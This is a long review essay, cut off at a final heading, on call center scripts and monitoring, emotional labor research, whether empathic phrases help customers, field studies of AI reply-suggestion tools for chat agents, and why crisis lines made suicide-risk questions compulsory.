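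The experiment tested economists' "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false pledge earns an employee $1 and getting caught costs her $20. If the company catches one false pledge in ten, each one costs her $2 on average, and the model predicts that she will be honest. If it catches one in fifty, the average cost is 40 cents, and the model predicts that she will cheat.

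Nagin and colleagues found that a significant fraction of employees cheated more when checking seemed to relax, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general. This correlation doesn't prove that better treatment would make people more honest, but it suggests that a company can't predict how its staff will react from pay and the audit rate alone.

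Inventing a pledge is also much riskier than saying "I understand" without meaning it, because a call to the donor can expose a false pledge but no recording can prove that an agent's sympathy was insincere. An agent who would never commit fraud might therefore still recite sympathetic phrases for credit.

The second experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, looked directly at work that nobody was checking. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and they monitored some of them and penalized their mistakes. Monitoring made the students more accurate only when the penalties were harsh. The researchers did not monitor punctuality, but the monitored students became substantially less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. Monitoring made no difference to theft, and 10% of the students stole overall.

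The multitask model predicts side effects like the drop in punctuality, but it doesn't fully explain this one. Under mild penalties, the students became less punctual without becoming more accurate, so they can't simply have shifted effort from punctuality to accuracy. They may have resented being checked. If call center agents react the same way, a scorecard could reduce their goodwill toward the company even if no bonus depends on it.

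### Breaking the rules

Some of the behavior that monitoring suppresses is bad for callers. Hultgren quotes an agent whom the sociologist Steve Taylor interviewed in the 1990s. The agent changed her accent and her words depending on whether the supervisor was listening. When she was sure nobody was listening, she had been "really short with bad customers", which she called "a great feeling". Being monitored made her contain her anger, which was hard on her but presumably better for the customer.

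Other agents broke rules because they thought they could serve the caller better. One Thistle agent found the closing question "is there anything else I can help you with?" insincere and refused to ask it. He told Hultgren that he always used his own words to make sure the caller needed nothing else. If so, he served the rule's purpose but gave up the credit for following it, the opposite of ritual compliance.

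Another agent dreaded the security check because it seemed to treat callers as possible fraudsters. He would apologize and explain that the system wouldn't let him open the file without a date of birth. Blaming the system went against Thistle's guidelines, but he broke this minor rule about wording so that he could follow the important rule about security checks without giving offense.

A third agent sometimes skipped the security check when he knew the caller well, although he realized it could cost him his annual bonus. This saved the caller some trouble, but it is harder to defend, because the check protects customers from impostors and an agent who relies on recognizing voices will eventually make a mistake.

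The clearest case of agents defying a rule comes from Mermaid, where they had to sell something extra to 30% of callers. Danish law did not allow unsolicited sales attempts, so agents had to ask permission before turning from a customer's problem to a sale. Mermaid posted suggested wordings on the office walls, and its four call centers competed to ask most often. In the calls Hultgren collected, agents asked in four of the 70 cases where they should have.

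They did meet the sales targets. One agent said "you can't bloody do that", because the customer would think she was about to palm something off on them. She was probably right about how it would feel, and her reluctance shows that an agent may care more about the caller's opinion of her than about a rule that management is pushing hard. But a customer who hears the question can say no before the sales talk starts. Skipping it made the conversation smoother and a sale easier, but took away a protection that the law gave the customer.

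### Ritual or sensible adaptation?

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations often adopt departments, programs and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. When a procedure would interfere with the work, the organization keeps it officially but lets people work differently, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They give the example of hospitals, which are expected to treat patients and try to ignore information about how many they cure.

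Meyer and Rowan think decoupling lets an organization keep the public's confidence while its staff deal with problems the official rules did not foresee. They don't regard it as fraud, and think it may even be the best way to get people to do their work well. The agent who checked in his own words that the caller had everything he needed is a good example.

Call centers fit the theory badly in one respect. Meyer and Rowan expect organizations that decouple to avoid inspection, because an inspector would discover the gap, but Thistle recorded every call. Meyer and Rowan also say that organizations control work closely when its results are easy to evaluate and rely more on ceremony when they are not. A call center can time a call to the second, but it has no simple way to tell whether the caller felt cared for. This would explain why Thistle's agents took the time targets seriously and treated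 the prescribed courtesies more loosely.

The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s and spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. An audit can become a ceremony that reassures the public by confirming that the right records and procedures exist, but reveals little about the quality of the work. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. Staff may produce what the auditor wants to see and otherwise carry on as before, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may "colonize" the work, so that people come to value whatever the auditor counts.

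Some agents at Thistle show signs of colonization. One told Hultgren that she now said "however" instead of "but", because "but" was too negative. Another had stopped saying "no problem" after a coach told her that it hinted at a problem. Both had sincerely come to believe that this was good service, although it is hard to see how saying "however" instead of "but" helps a caller.

Power reports in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) that critics accused him of having "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that he had picked cases where auditing had the effects he described and paid too little attention to others. In his newer account, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), auditing does not inherently undermine the value of the work and may add to it. Hultgren likewise chose her example calls because they illustrate what gets in the way of following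 the rules, so her counts, which cover all the calls, are better evidence of what agents usually did.

Those counts mostly suggest that agents adapted the script sensibly. They left out lines that didn't suit the call, shortened long questions to "OK?", and usually responded when a caller had a real difficulty. The repeated names look more like ritual, but even that is uncertain because Hultgren did not survey callers about their reactions.

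She suggests that call centers could stop regulating language altogether and rely on agents' existing conversational skills. Her evidence doesn't support going that far. It includes no comparable calls from agents without rules, and the unasked sales question and the skipped security checks show that an agent's own judgment does not always protect the customer. A smaller change would deal with many of the failures in her examples. A company could keep strict wording for legal and security steps, and elsewhere give agents credit for fulfilling a rule's purpose in their own words. It could also let coaches mark a rule "not applicable". Hultgren notes that scorecards don't normally have that option, so an agent may lose points for not sympathizing with a caller who has no complaint.

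## What does performing required feeling do to the worker?

An agent has to say the phrases on the scorecard and sound as if he means them. An employer's requirement to show a certain feeling is called a display rule. Psychologists call the gap between what the rule requires and what the worker feels emotional dissonance. Hochschild thought that keeping up this gap for long would strain workers, and researchers have since tested this in many service jobs.

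### From a display rule to strain

Grandey (2000), in *Emotional regulation in the workplace*, explains emotional labor through the psychology of emotion regulation, which studies how people influence the feelings they have and show. Suppose a caller tells an agent that he and his company are useless. The explanation then goes roughly like this:

1. The insult makes the agent angry.
2. His employer wants him to sound sorry, so he can't let the anger show.
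3. He can surface act by working only on his voice, or deep act, perhaps by telling himself that the caller has been without a phone for a week and is worried about losing customers.
4. If the deep acting succeeds, the gap closes, and he can sound sorry without much more effort. If he surface acts, the gap stays open, and he has to watch his voice until the call ends.
5. The next call may arrive within seconds, while he is still angry.

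In Grandey's model, surface acting is tiring because the agent has to keep it up, and he may also feel like a fraud. Deep acting takes effort too, but mostly at the start. The model also allows for differences between people, such as emotional intelligence, and between workplaces, such as supervisor support.

A script produces dissonance when it calls for a feeling the agent doesn't have. He may mean the apology he reads out, but if he must sound delighted on every call, he will probably often have to fake it.

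### What the meta-analyses found

*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011), a meta-analysis, pooled 494 correlations from 95 earlier studies. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, 1 means that they move together perfectly, and −1 means that they move in perfectly opposite directions.

| | Signs of impaired well-being | Job attitudes | Performance |
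|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance and surface acting | .39 to .48 | −.24 to −.40 | −.05 to −.20 |
| Deep acting | weak | weak | .18 with emotional performance, .37 with customer satisfaction |

The correlations with well-being are large for research of this kind. If the correlation is .45 and both measures follow a bell curve, about 65% of workers who surface act more than the typical worker are also worse off than the typical worker, compared with about 35% of those who surface act less. Surface acting and strain clearly go together, but many workers who surface act a lot are doing fine.

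Hülsheger and Schewe also found that surface acting explains only part of the link between dissonance and poor well-being. This makes sense, because being angry at work is unpleasant even if the worker doesn't hide it.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2012) sorted the forms of emotional labor by whether the worker's feeling matched the display. They found worse health, attitudes and performance only where the two didn't match. Mismatched forms were also the only ones that helped explain the link between display rules and burnout. A rule that workers must be friendly therefore seems to harm them mostly by making them pretend.

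### Does faking exhaust people, or do exhausted people fake?

These correlations don't show what causes what. QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor*, a guide from an American center that studies the child welfare workforce, makes the same point about the meta-analyses of what leads people to surface act. Exhaustion could lead to surface acting, since a worn-out agent may have no energy left for deep acting and put on a warm voice instead.

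A bad job could also cause both surface acting and exhaustion. *Synthesizing What We Know and Looking Ahead* (2011), another meta-analysis, found more surface acting in jobs with heavy demands, little autonomy and little social support. Such jobs would probably tire people even if they never had to fake a feeling. Deep acting was more common where contact with customers was long and intensive, perhaps because it is easier to sympathize with someone after hearing their whole story.

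Diary studies compare the same worker at different times. Totterdell and Holman (2003), in *Emotion Regulation in Customer Service Roles*, gave pocket computers to 18 call center employees. Every two hours at work for two weeks, the employees recorded what had happened, what they felt, what they showed, and how well they were doing. They made 537 reports, about 30 each. The results supported many parts of the emotion regulation model, but only if "regulation" meant managing feelings for the employer's purposes rather than for the worker's own sake.

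A diary study rules out the explanation that gloomier people fake more. It is less able to show whether faking or tiredness came first, because an employee who reports both at the same moment could already have been tired. The sample was also small, with eighteen people from one call center. A stronger test would change the display rules for some randomly chosen agents and follow them and the other agents for months.

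In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey (2023) pooled 545 correlations from 175 studies and still described the consequences of emotional labor for employees as somewhat uncertain.

### Scripts and timed calls

Deery, Iverson and Walsh (2002), in *Work Relationships in Telephone Call Centres*, surveyed 480 operators at five telecommunications call centers in Australia. Operators' dealings with customers, a high workload and a lack of variety were all associated with greater emotional exhaustion, and more exhausted operators were absent more often.

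The survey also asked operators whether they agreed with the statement "I don't like speaking in a scripted way to customers". Those who agreed were more exhausted. But Sprigg (2010) points out in *Psychosocial Risk Factors for Call Centre Employees* that this finding is close to circular. The statement measures how much operators dislike scripts, not how much they use them, and someone who is exhausted may well dislike most things about the job.

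Sprigg's own survey avoided this problem by asking whether people followed a set script. It covered 823 call handlers at 36 British call centers in nine industries, from banks to emergency services. About a third followed a script, and about half said their employer constantly recorded the length of their calls and the pauses between them. Sprigg measured strain by how often the job made people feel, for example, "tense", "worried" or "miserable".

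People who worked from scripts were under more strain, and so were people under constant monitoring. After Sprigg allowed for age, gender and industry, the standardized effect was small for scripts (.12) and nearly three times as large for monitoring (.33).

Sprigg then added seven features of the job to the analysis, including workload, control over how to do the work, and conflicting demands. The effects of scripts and monitoring fell to .06 and .04, too small to distinguish from zero. Call handlers with scripts had heavier workloads, less control, and more conflicting demands than those without, and these differences could account for nearly all their extra strain. They were no clearer about what their role required, although scripts are supposed to help with that.

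If Sprigg is right, a company could keep its script and still spare its agents much of the strain, for example by giving them more time between calls. Sprigg suggests something similar, but the survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show that this would work.

The study is also weaker evidence about scripted sympathy than it may seem. A "set script" could be anything from a legal notice to a full speech. The monitoring question was about timing, and no question covered whether supervisors gave points for sounding caring. But one call handler reported always being aware of the time while customers talked, and worrying that wishing they would finish meant not listening properly.

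### Monitoring as coaching and as surveillance

Managers can use the same recording to help an agent improve or to fire him. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) reports that a 2002 call center study by Holman, Chissick and Totterdell found less depression, anxiety and exhaustion where managers used monitoring to develop employees than where they used it to discipline them.

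O'Brady and Doellgast tested the idea on 1,894 unionized workers at six American telecommunications companies. They asked workers how much they agreed that information from monitoring "is used to help develop your skills and abilities", and whether the metrics were reasonable. They measured exhaustion with six questions, such as how often workers felt burned out.

Few of the workers thought their monitoring was meant to help them. Their average answer to the question about developing skills was 1.96 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Their average exhaustion was 4.95 on a six-point scale from "never" to "daily".

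Workers who did see the monitoring as coaching were less exhausted. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the coaching question went with exhaustion about 0.23 standard deviations lower. Perceived fairness accounted for about a third of this association, since these workers were also more likely to find the metrics reasonable. Fairness itself had a slightly larger effect on exhaustion, at 0.29.

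Only 5.4% of the workers who received the survey took part, and angry or exhausted people may have been more willing to answer. A worker who is fed up may also rate everything badly, including the coaching. O'Brady and Doellgast's interviews with union representatives are useful here because they describe what managers did.

At one company, a written agreement let employees choose whether a supervisor sat beside them or listened electronically, and promised feedback by the end of the day. Managers could not discipline anyone over a monitored call unless it involved something serious, such as fraud or gross abuse of a customer, or coaching had already failed. Elsewhere, representatives described supervisors who listened remotely and sent messages that appeared on the agent's screen during a call. One said corrective action was mostly about moving employees to a higher level of discipline.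 Another described an employee who received a misconduct code for saying "service" instead of "services".

Many call centers combine coaching with grading. At Thistle, the coach who advised an agent also set the grade that affected his bonus. This gives an agent a reason to defend a bad call instead of asking how to handle the next one better. One American union dealt with part of this problem by agreeing that only eight monitored calls a month could count toward discipline.

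Monitoring can improve the work, at least as employers measure it. Bhave (2014), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance*, followed employees over time and found that call quality was better when less time passed between assessments. This is good evidence that agents respond to frequent checks. But the quality scores came from the employer's metrics, so if these gave credit for set phrases, agents might have improved their scores partly by using more of them.

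The improvement may also have drawbacks. Jeske and Santuzzi surveyed 190 working students for *Monitoring what and how* and found that those under close monitoring, such as cameras or recordings of their chats and phone calls, were less satisfied and less committed to their employer.

### Objections to Hochschild

Hochschild accepted that emotional labor could be good, but critics think she still made it sound too harmful. In 1993, the sociologist Amy Wharton published a survey of bank and hospital employees. On the whole, those whose jobs called for emotional labor were no more exhausted than the others, and they were somewhat more satisfied with their work. Emotional labor was harder on workers who had little say in how they did their jobs.

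Both findings can be true because Wharton compared kinds of jobs, while the meta-analyses compared how much people fake their feelings. Someone who likes people may choose a job full of emotional labor and rarely need to fake.

Robin Leidner, a sociologist who worked the till at McDonald's, argues in her 1993 book *Fast Food, Fast Talk* that scripts can protect workers. An agent reciting the company's words can tell himself that a rude customer is angry at the company. He also doesn't have to think of a polite answer while someone is shouting at him. Reciting a script is surface acting, but it may be easier on him than trying to feel sorry for the person insulting him.

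The protection depends on the script being decent. A union representative told O'Brady and Doellgast that agents at two companies had to say "always happy to help you out with that", and that rigid use of the script made calls worse. That sentence may well infuriate a customer who has called three times about the same bill, and the agent then has to deal with the reaction.

Sharon Bolton, who wrote about airline cabin crew with Carol Boyd in 2003, objects that Hochschild treats workers' feelings as though the company owned them. Bolton sees the crew as skilled people who decide how much feeling to put into an encounter. They may give one passenger an empty smile and another real kindness that no rule required. An employer can easily interfere with this choice by requiring kindness, because an agent who has to sympathize with everyone can no longer offer sympathy as something extra.

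Most of this research discusses worker discretion. Wilk and Cappelli (2009) argue that call center work will always be somewhat stressful, but that how employers control the pace and content of calls can affect how stressful customer contact is. What the work means to a person may matter too. *A diary and experience sampling method of performance pressure and service performance* found that surface acting was less strongly linked to performing the required parts of the job among service workers who saw their work as a calling.

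The critics have a good case that many service workers don't fake much and that a script can sometimes make faking easier, but they have not shown that faking is harmless. An agent with a heavy workload, no control over what he says and a supervisor looking for mistakes has few of the advantages they describe.

### How long can a worker keep it up?

None of these studies measured how long a person can sustain a display of emotion. Some people evidently manage it for years, since 16% of the call handlers in Sprigg's survey had been at the same call center for six years or more. How long a worker can keep it up probably depends on how often he has to fake and how much time he has to recover between bad calls.

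Sprigg's review cites an estimate that about half of American call center staff left each year around 2000. It also cites a study of 14 Swiss call centers where annual turnover ranged from 8% to 50%. The Swiss agents most often blamed monotony, so these figures are not a good measure of emotional strain. Another Swiss study in the review found that call center agents were about as well off as a group of cooks, sales assistants, nurses, bank clerks and electronics technicians, and less inclined to quit.

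Agents who can't keep up the display sometimes snap at callers. Some wait until nobody is listening in, like the agent who was "really short with bad customers". Others stay home, which would fit the link between exhaustion and absence that Deery and colleagues found.

An agent can also stop caring about customers and keep talking to them. O'Brady and Doellgast write that emotional exhaustion can lead workers to depersonalize customers, or treat them as objects to process. *Emotional Empathy during Service Encounters*, a study of front-line employees, suggests that workers may even find relief in detaching themselves from customers, since those who did so seemed able to escape strain. How long they had been in the job did not explain the pattern. A supervisor would probably notice an agent who shouts but may miss one who has detached himself, because he can still say the right phrases in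 every call.

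## Do empathic phrases help customers?

There are three separate questions about an empathic phrase: whether customers notice it, whether they think it is sincere, and whether it leaves them better off. Most studies address only one or two of them. For example, a customer whose pension form hasn't arrived may hardly notice when the agent says "I understand that must be really frustrating for you." She may notice it but think he is reading it off a screen. Or she may believe he means it but still not have the form when the call ends.

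### Which kinds of empathy callers respond to

For a doctoral thesis, *Communication Strategies of Call Center Agents*, Clark (2011) analyzed recorded calls to a financial services call center in Singapore. Clark first listed the strategies that agents used in 75 calls, then searched 1,560 calls for ones in which the customer put the agent under stress. Agents used some strategies to build solidarity with the caller and the others to control the conversation.

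Agents who built more solidarity scored higher on courtesy and effectiveness and were not significantly less efficient, which is encouraging for managers who worry that warmth wastes time. Agents who controlled the conversation more scored higher on efficiency and effectiveness but lower on courtesy. However, the scores came from raters rather than callers. A rater who hears an agent building solidarity will almost inevitably call the agent courteous, so the effectiveness result is more informative than the courtesy result.

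*Is Empathy Effective for Customer Service?* (Clark, Murfett, Rogers and Ang, 2012) draws on 289 stressful calls to a financial services call center and distinguishes three kinds of empathic expression. Affective expressions convey feeling, as in "I'm sorry". Attentive expressions show that the agent is listening. An agent might ask the customer with the missing form, "So it should have come on the third?" Cognitive expressions show that the agent understands the caller's position. The same agent might say, "And you can't pay the builder until it does."

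The affective expressions were less effective than the other two kinds, which could draw very positive responses. Callers differed enormously, though, in how much empathy they needed. Thistle's suggested lines, such as "I'm sorry you've had that experience", are mostly affective, perhaps because a company can write them in advance, unlike the line about the builder, which depends on the caller mentioning him first.

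The researchers judged effectiveness by how callers responded in the conversation. This reflects the customer's view better than a scorecard does, but it misses callers who appreciated a kind word but didn't show it.

### Can customers tell when an agent is faking?

In 2005, the psychologist Alicia Grandey and her colleagues published an experiment with videos of a hotel check-in. They varied whether the clerk's friendliness looked authentic and whether the clerk did the job well. Viewers found the authentic-looking clerk friendlier, but authenticity made them more satisfied only if the clerk also did the job well. In a second study, restaurant customers were more satisfied when they thought their server's friendliness was genuine. But a good meal might have made the friendliness seem more genuine, so the experiment is better evidence.

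Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Walsh (2009) studied 285 real service encounters. Employees reported how much they had surface acted or deep acted, and the customers they had served rated the service. Customers gave better ratings when employees reported more deep acting. The strength of the link between acting strategy and ratings also depended on how accurately customers detected the strategy, which suggests that faking does less damage when customers don't notice it.

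Both teams studied encounters in which the customer could usually see the employee. In a text chat, customers see only the words, so they can't tell from a sympathetic sentence whether the agent typed it with feeling or sent it with one click. They probably judge sincerity mostly by whether the sentence fits what they have just written.

### Sympathy and solving the problem

Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, tested whether sympathetic talk makes problem-solving more or less satisfying to customers. They began with 102 encounters from *Airline*, a documentary television series that showed easyJet and Southwest staff dealing with passengers. They split the encounters into short segments and counted the employee's problem-solving words, such as "investigate" and "because", and relational words, such as "sorry" and "appreciate". Assistants watched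 with the sound off and rated how satisfied the passengers looked, based on their faces and gestures.

Passengers looked happier when the employee used more problem-solving words, especially late in the encounter. When the employee used very few relational words, the estimated effect of problem-solving words rose from 0.28 in the first segment to 1.54 in the fifth, but when the employee used a great many, the effect was never distinguishable from zero. Smiling and other cheerful displays weakened the effect similarly.

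A crude word count could mislead, since the relational list also contained "yeah" and "hello". The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 568 Americans who had recently flown. Each listened to a passenger reporting a lost bag or a missed flight to an agent. The agent varied in how much they did to solve the problem and how much sympathy they expressed, but always used the same number of words, and the passenger always got the same solution. The next table shows how much more satisfied listeners were than those whose agent offered little of either.

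| What the agent offered | Lost bag | Missed flight |
|---|---|---|
| Less problem-solving, more sympathy | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| More problem-solving, less sympathy | +0.78 | +0.94 |
| More of both | +0.39 | +0.51 |

When an agent was unhelpful, the gains from extra sympathy (first row) were too small to distinguish from zero. Extra sympathy also roughly halved the credit a helpful agent got for being helpful. Marinova and colleagues think customers with an urgent problem see repeated apologies as a distraction from solving it.

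However, even the less sympathetic agents were courteous. Listeners rated their relational behavior 5.03 and 5.47 out of 7, compared with 5.79 and 5.88 for the more sympathetic agents. Listeners noticed the added sympathy, but the experiment tested only its effect when an agent was already courteous. The results fit the advice in COPC's manual that customers expect a minimum of courtesy and gain nothing from extra. They don't show that an agent could safely drop courtesy altogether.

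The voices were also computer-generated, which may have made the sympathy sound hollow, although the television encounters involved real people and showed the same pattern. A lost bag is mainly a practical problem, and the researchers cite a meta-analysis in which relational behavior helped less after failures that involved no psychological loss. A widow closing her husband's account may want more sympathy than a passenger running for a gate, and people who contact a crisis line usually want something different from either.

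The best time for warmth is less clear. Marinova and colleagues argue that customers accept sympathy at the start, while the agent is finding out what went wrong, but lose patience with it later. In *How Frontline Employees' Relational Communication in Online Service Interactions Drives Customer Satisfaction*, Grewal, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a field study of online service chats. They recommend that agents begin with the task and gradually become warmer, and suggest that friendliness can seem artificial before the agent has shown any competence.

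The settings may explain the disagreement. Someone at an airport gets more anxious as departure approaches, while a customer in a chat may relax once the agent has found the order. Grewal and colleagues, who backed up their main findings with four experiments, also found that agents did better when they matched the customer's level of warmth. Thistle's scorecard had no category for this.

### Specific words as a sign of listening

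An agent can show attention without mentioning feelings, by referring to details of the customer's problem. An agent could say "I'll look into that for you" on any call, but could hardly say "I'll check whether your pension withdrawal form went out on Monday" without having listened.

In *How Concrete Language Shapes Customer Satisfaction*, Packard and Berger (2021) tested whether customers respond to this difference. According to the Institute for Public Relations, they studied 200 calls to an American clothing retailer, 941 written exchanges with a Canadian retailer, and 1,102 people in three further studies. Customers were more satisfied and bought more when employees used concrete language, meaning wording that is specific and easy to picture. Satisfaction in the phone calls was 8.9% higher, according to *How to improve customer satisfaction with concrete language*, a consultant's article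 from Toister Solutions.

In real calls, an agent who speaks concretely may also know more about the products or have an easier problem to solve. The later studies help to rule out these explanations. Packard and Berger argue that concrete wording works because customers take it as a sign that the employee is listening, which fits the success of attentive and cognitive expressions in the Singapore team's calls.

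This is another reason for companies to score agents on steps that require attention to the customer, such as naming the customer's actual item or problem.

### When software suggests the words

The strongest evidence in favor of suggested wording comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; journal version 2025), a study of 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to customers of an American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. During 2020 and 2021, the company gave 1,636 of them a tool, built on GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested replies.

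The tool's makers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, and then trained it further to favor replies that expressed empathy. It suggested replies such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore any suggestion, and on average they followed 38% of them.

Because the company could train only a few agents at a time, members of the same team got the tool in different months. The researchers could so compare each agent's work before and after getting the tool, and use agents without it to account for other changes. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Agents in their first month on the job improved most, and those with more than a year's experience didn't improve at all.

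Customers' messages also became more pleasant. Software rated their tone from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. But the company's post-chat surveys showed no increase in customer satisfaction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the empathic wording may have contributed to customers' better tone, but their measure of the agents' own tone barely moved, because agents had already sounded very positive. Customers may have been politer because agents understood their problems sooner. The tool changed the diagnosis, wording and speed at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the empathic wording.

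Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger randomized test at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a similar tool to about half of 5,940 recently hired chat agents. This tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, with no special emphasis on empathy.

| Effect of having the tool | American software company | Alibaba |
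|---|---|---|
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Whether the problem was solved | No significant change in the share resolved (82% before) | No significant change in the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days (38% before) |
| Customers' ratings | No meaningful change | Up 0.04 on a five-point scale |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more problems resolved per hour | Ratings up 0.81 |
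| Best fifth of agents | Slightly fewer problems resolved and slightly lower satisfaction | Ratings down 0.28 and slightly more customers returning |

At Alibaba, customers liked the conversations a little better but came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules about what agents could offer stayed the same. A better-worded reply can't get a customer a refund that the rules don't allow. Whether a manager thought the tool had improved the service would depend on whether they looked only at ratings or only at repeat contacts.

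The gain for Alibaba's weakest agents may be overstated. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and some agents at the bottom were probably unlucky in that period and would have recovered without the tool. Average ratings in the weakest group rose by 0.80 after the agents got the tool. The researchers estimate the tool's effect at 0.81, which attributes none of the rise to such a recovery. The loss among the best agents could be overstated for the same reason. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small losses in quality among the best agents in their study, and they checked for this problem and saw no strong sign of it.

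Suggestions can make good agents worse, possibly for two reasons. At Alibaba, agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have used the time they saved to attend to other customers, which slowed their replies in the original chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that good agents may accept an adequate sentence instead of thinking of a better one. Either way, a company has little reason to press suggested wording on its best staff.

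The suggested wording appears to help beginners learn the job as well as do it. The American tool sometimes crashed, and agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

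### When everyone uses the same phrase

If software passes on the best agents' sentences to everyone, agents should start to sound alike. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by scoring the similarity of chats from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same meaning). Strong and weak agents' chats scored 0.55 against each other without the software and 0.61 with it. One agent's chats from different months scored 0.67, so the software closed about half the gap between that score and 0.55. Weak agents' language changed more than strong agents' did. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics customers raised could also have changed.

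Sounding alike is good if weak agents have learned to explain things clearly, but it is a problem for phrases whose value depends on not everyone saying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents care about their callers. The caring ones say "I understand how frustrating that is" in 80% of the calls where it would fit, and the others say it in 20%, so a caller who hears it can infer an 80% chance that the agent cares. If the company then gives points for the phrase and both groups say it in 95% of those calls, the chance falls back to 50%, even if the caring agents mean it as much as before.

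The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973, using job applicants' education as his example, that a signal separates people who have some quality from people who don't only if it is harder to produce for those who don't. A stock phrase takes a second to say whether or not the agent has listened. Specific wording is better evidence of listening because an agent who hasn't listened will struggle to produce it. But that may change. Alibaba's tool drafts a statement of the customer's particular problem, which the agent can send with one click, so even an accurate summary no longer proves that a person was paying attention.

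A phrase can stop being informative and still be worth saying. Nobody takes "Dear" at the top of a letter as a sign of affection, but some readers would notice if it were missing. Similarly, "I'm sorry about that" may no longer persuade customers that the agent cares, but leaving it out could still seem rude.

Most of this is argument rather than evidence. Grandey's experiment shows that people react to whether friendliness looks authentic in a single encounter. It doesn't show that they come to doubt a phrase after hearing it from every company they call. Complaints like the one in *Fortune* show that some customers are tired of such phrases, but not how many. The American tool provides a little evidence that the phrases don't lose their value quickly. The average share of a team using it grew from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, and the improvement in customers' tone lasted.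 But these customers ran small businesses and probably didn't contact support often enough to grow tired of the phrases.

A large company could test the idea by randomly dividing its regions into two groups, having nearly all agents in the first group and only a few in the second use a phrase, and following the same customers for a year. If the argument is right, customers in the first group should respond less and less to the phrase, while responses in the second group should change little.

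## Why did crisis lines make certain questions compulsory, and did it work?

In 2007, the main American network of crisis lines told its counselors to ask about suicide on every call, because two studies had shown that they often didn't. A counselor who doesn't ask may never learn that the caller is in danger, which is a more serious risk than that of a call center agent who may sound cold after leaving out a sympathetic phrase.

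### Half the callers were never asked

The psychologist Brian Mishara and his colleagues silently monitored 1,431 calls to 14 centers in the 1-800-SUICIDE network. Counselors did not ask 723 of the callers, just over half, whether they were thinking about suicide, according to a summary of the study in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007).

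Counselors also often skipped follow-up questions that their own directors had told them to ask. Suicidal thoughts came up in 474 calls, and in 46% of those the counselor did not ask how the caller planned to act on them. In 159 calls, the counselor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had a plan, but counselors asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

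Many of the 723 callers probably had no suicidal thoughts. But the second study, led by John Kalafat, shows that callers don't always mention such thoughts, and that counselors don't always follow up when they do. His team interviewed 801 callers whom eight centers had classed as in crisis but not suicidal. About three weeks after their calls, 52 of them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they phoned. Of these, 27 said they had told the counselor, yet the centers had not assessed their risk. The other 25 had apparently not mentioned their thoughts, and a direct question would at least have given them a chance to.

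Some counselors may have feared that asking about suicide would upset callers or put the idea into their heads. Joiner and colleagues cite a randomized trial with young people that found no sign of either, even among those already at risk. They also note that doctors and mental health professionals often fail to ask. Being good at comforting people evidently didn't ensure that a counselor would ask. The counselors Mishara's team monitored were helping many of their callers in other ways, and 40% of callers were more hopeful at the end of the call than at the start.

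### The 2007 standards

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which became 988 in 2022, made the question compulsory. Its experts and center directors recommended asking at least three questions on every call: whether the caller is thinking about suicide now, whether she has thought about it in the past two months, and whether she has ever attempted it. The question about the past two months can help a caller who isn't ready to talk about today. Asking about an earlier attempt can reveal how she got through it.

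A "yes" could prompt a fuller assessment, which covers four areas:

- **Desire** is the wish to die, along with feelings that contribute to it, such as hopelessness or believing oneself a burden.
- **Capability** covers things that make a person more able to act on the wish, such as a past attempt, intoxication or severe lack of sleep.
- **Intent** covers a plan, preparations, a stated intention to die, or an attempt in progress.
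- **Buffers** are reasons and supports for staying alive, such as a friend in the house, plans for the future, or a good connection with the counselor.

Joiner and colleagues explain how the areas combine:

| What the counselor finds | Risk with strong buffers | Risk with weak buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, capability and intent | High | High |
| Desire and one of the other two | Moderate | About as high as with all three |
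| Capability, intent or both, without desire | Moderate | Serious enough for active intervention |
| Desire alone | Usually low | Usually low |

No number of buffers makes up for suicidal desire, capability and intent together, because some people have died by suicide despite having much to live for. On Thistle's scorecard, by contrast, courtesy could make up for a mistake.

The case for asking is stronger than the case for this table. Joiner and colleagues based the framework on research about each area but acknowledged that nobody had evaluated the framework as a whole. Nine years later, in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), Gould, Lake and colleagues still knew of no study that had tested how much the areas contribute to imminent risk.

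### What RAND's form records

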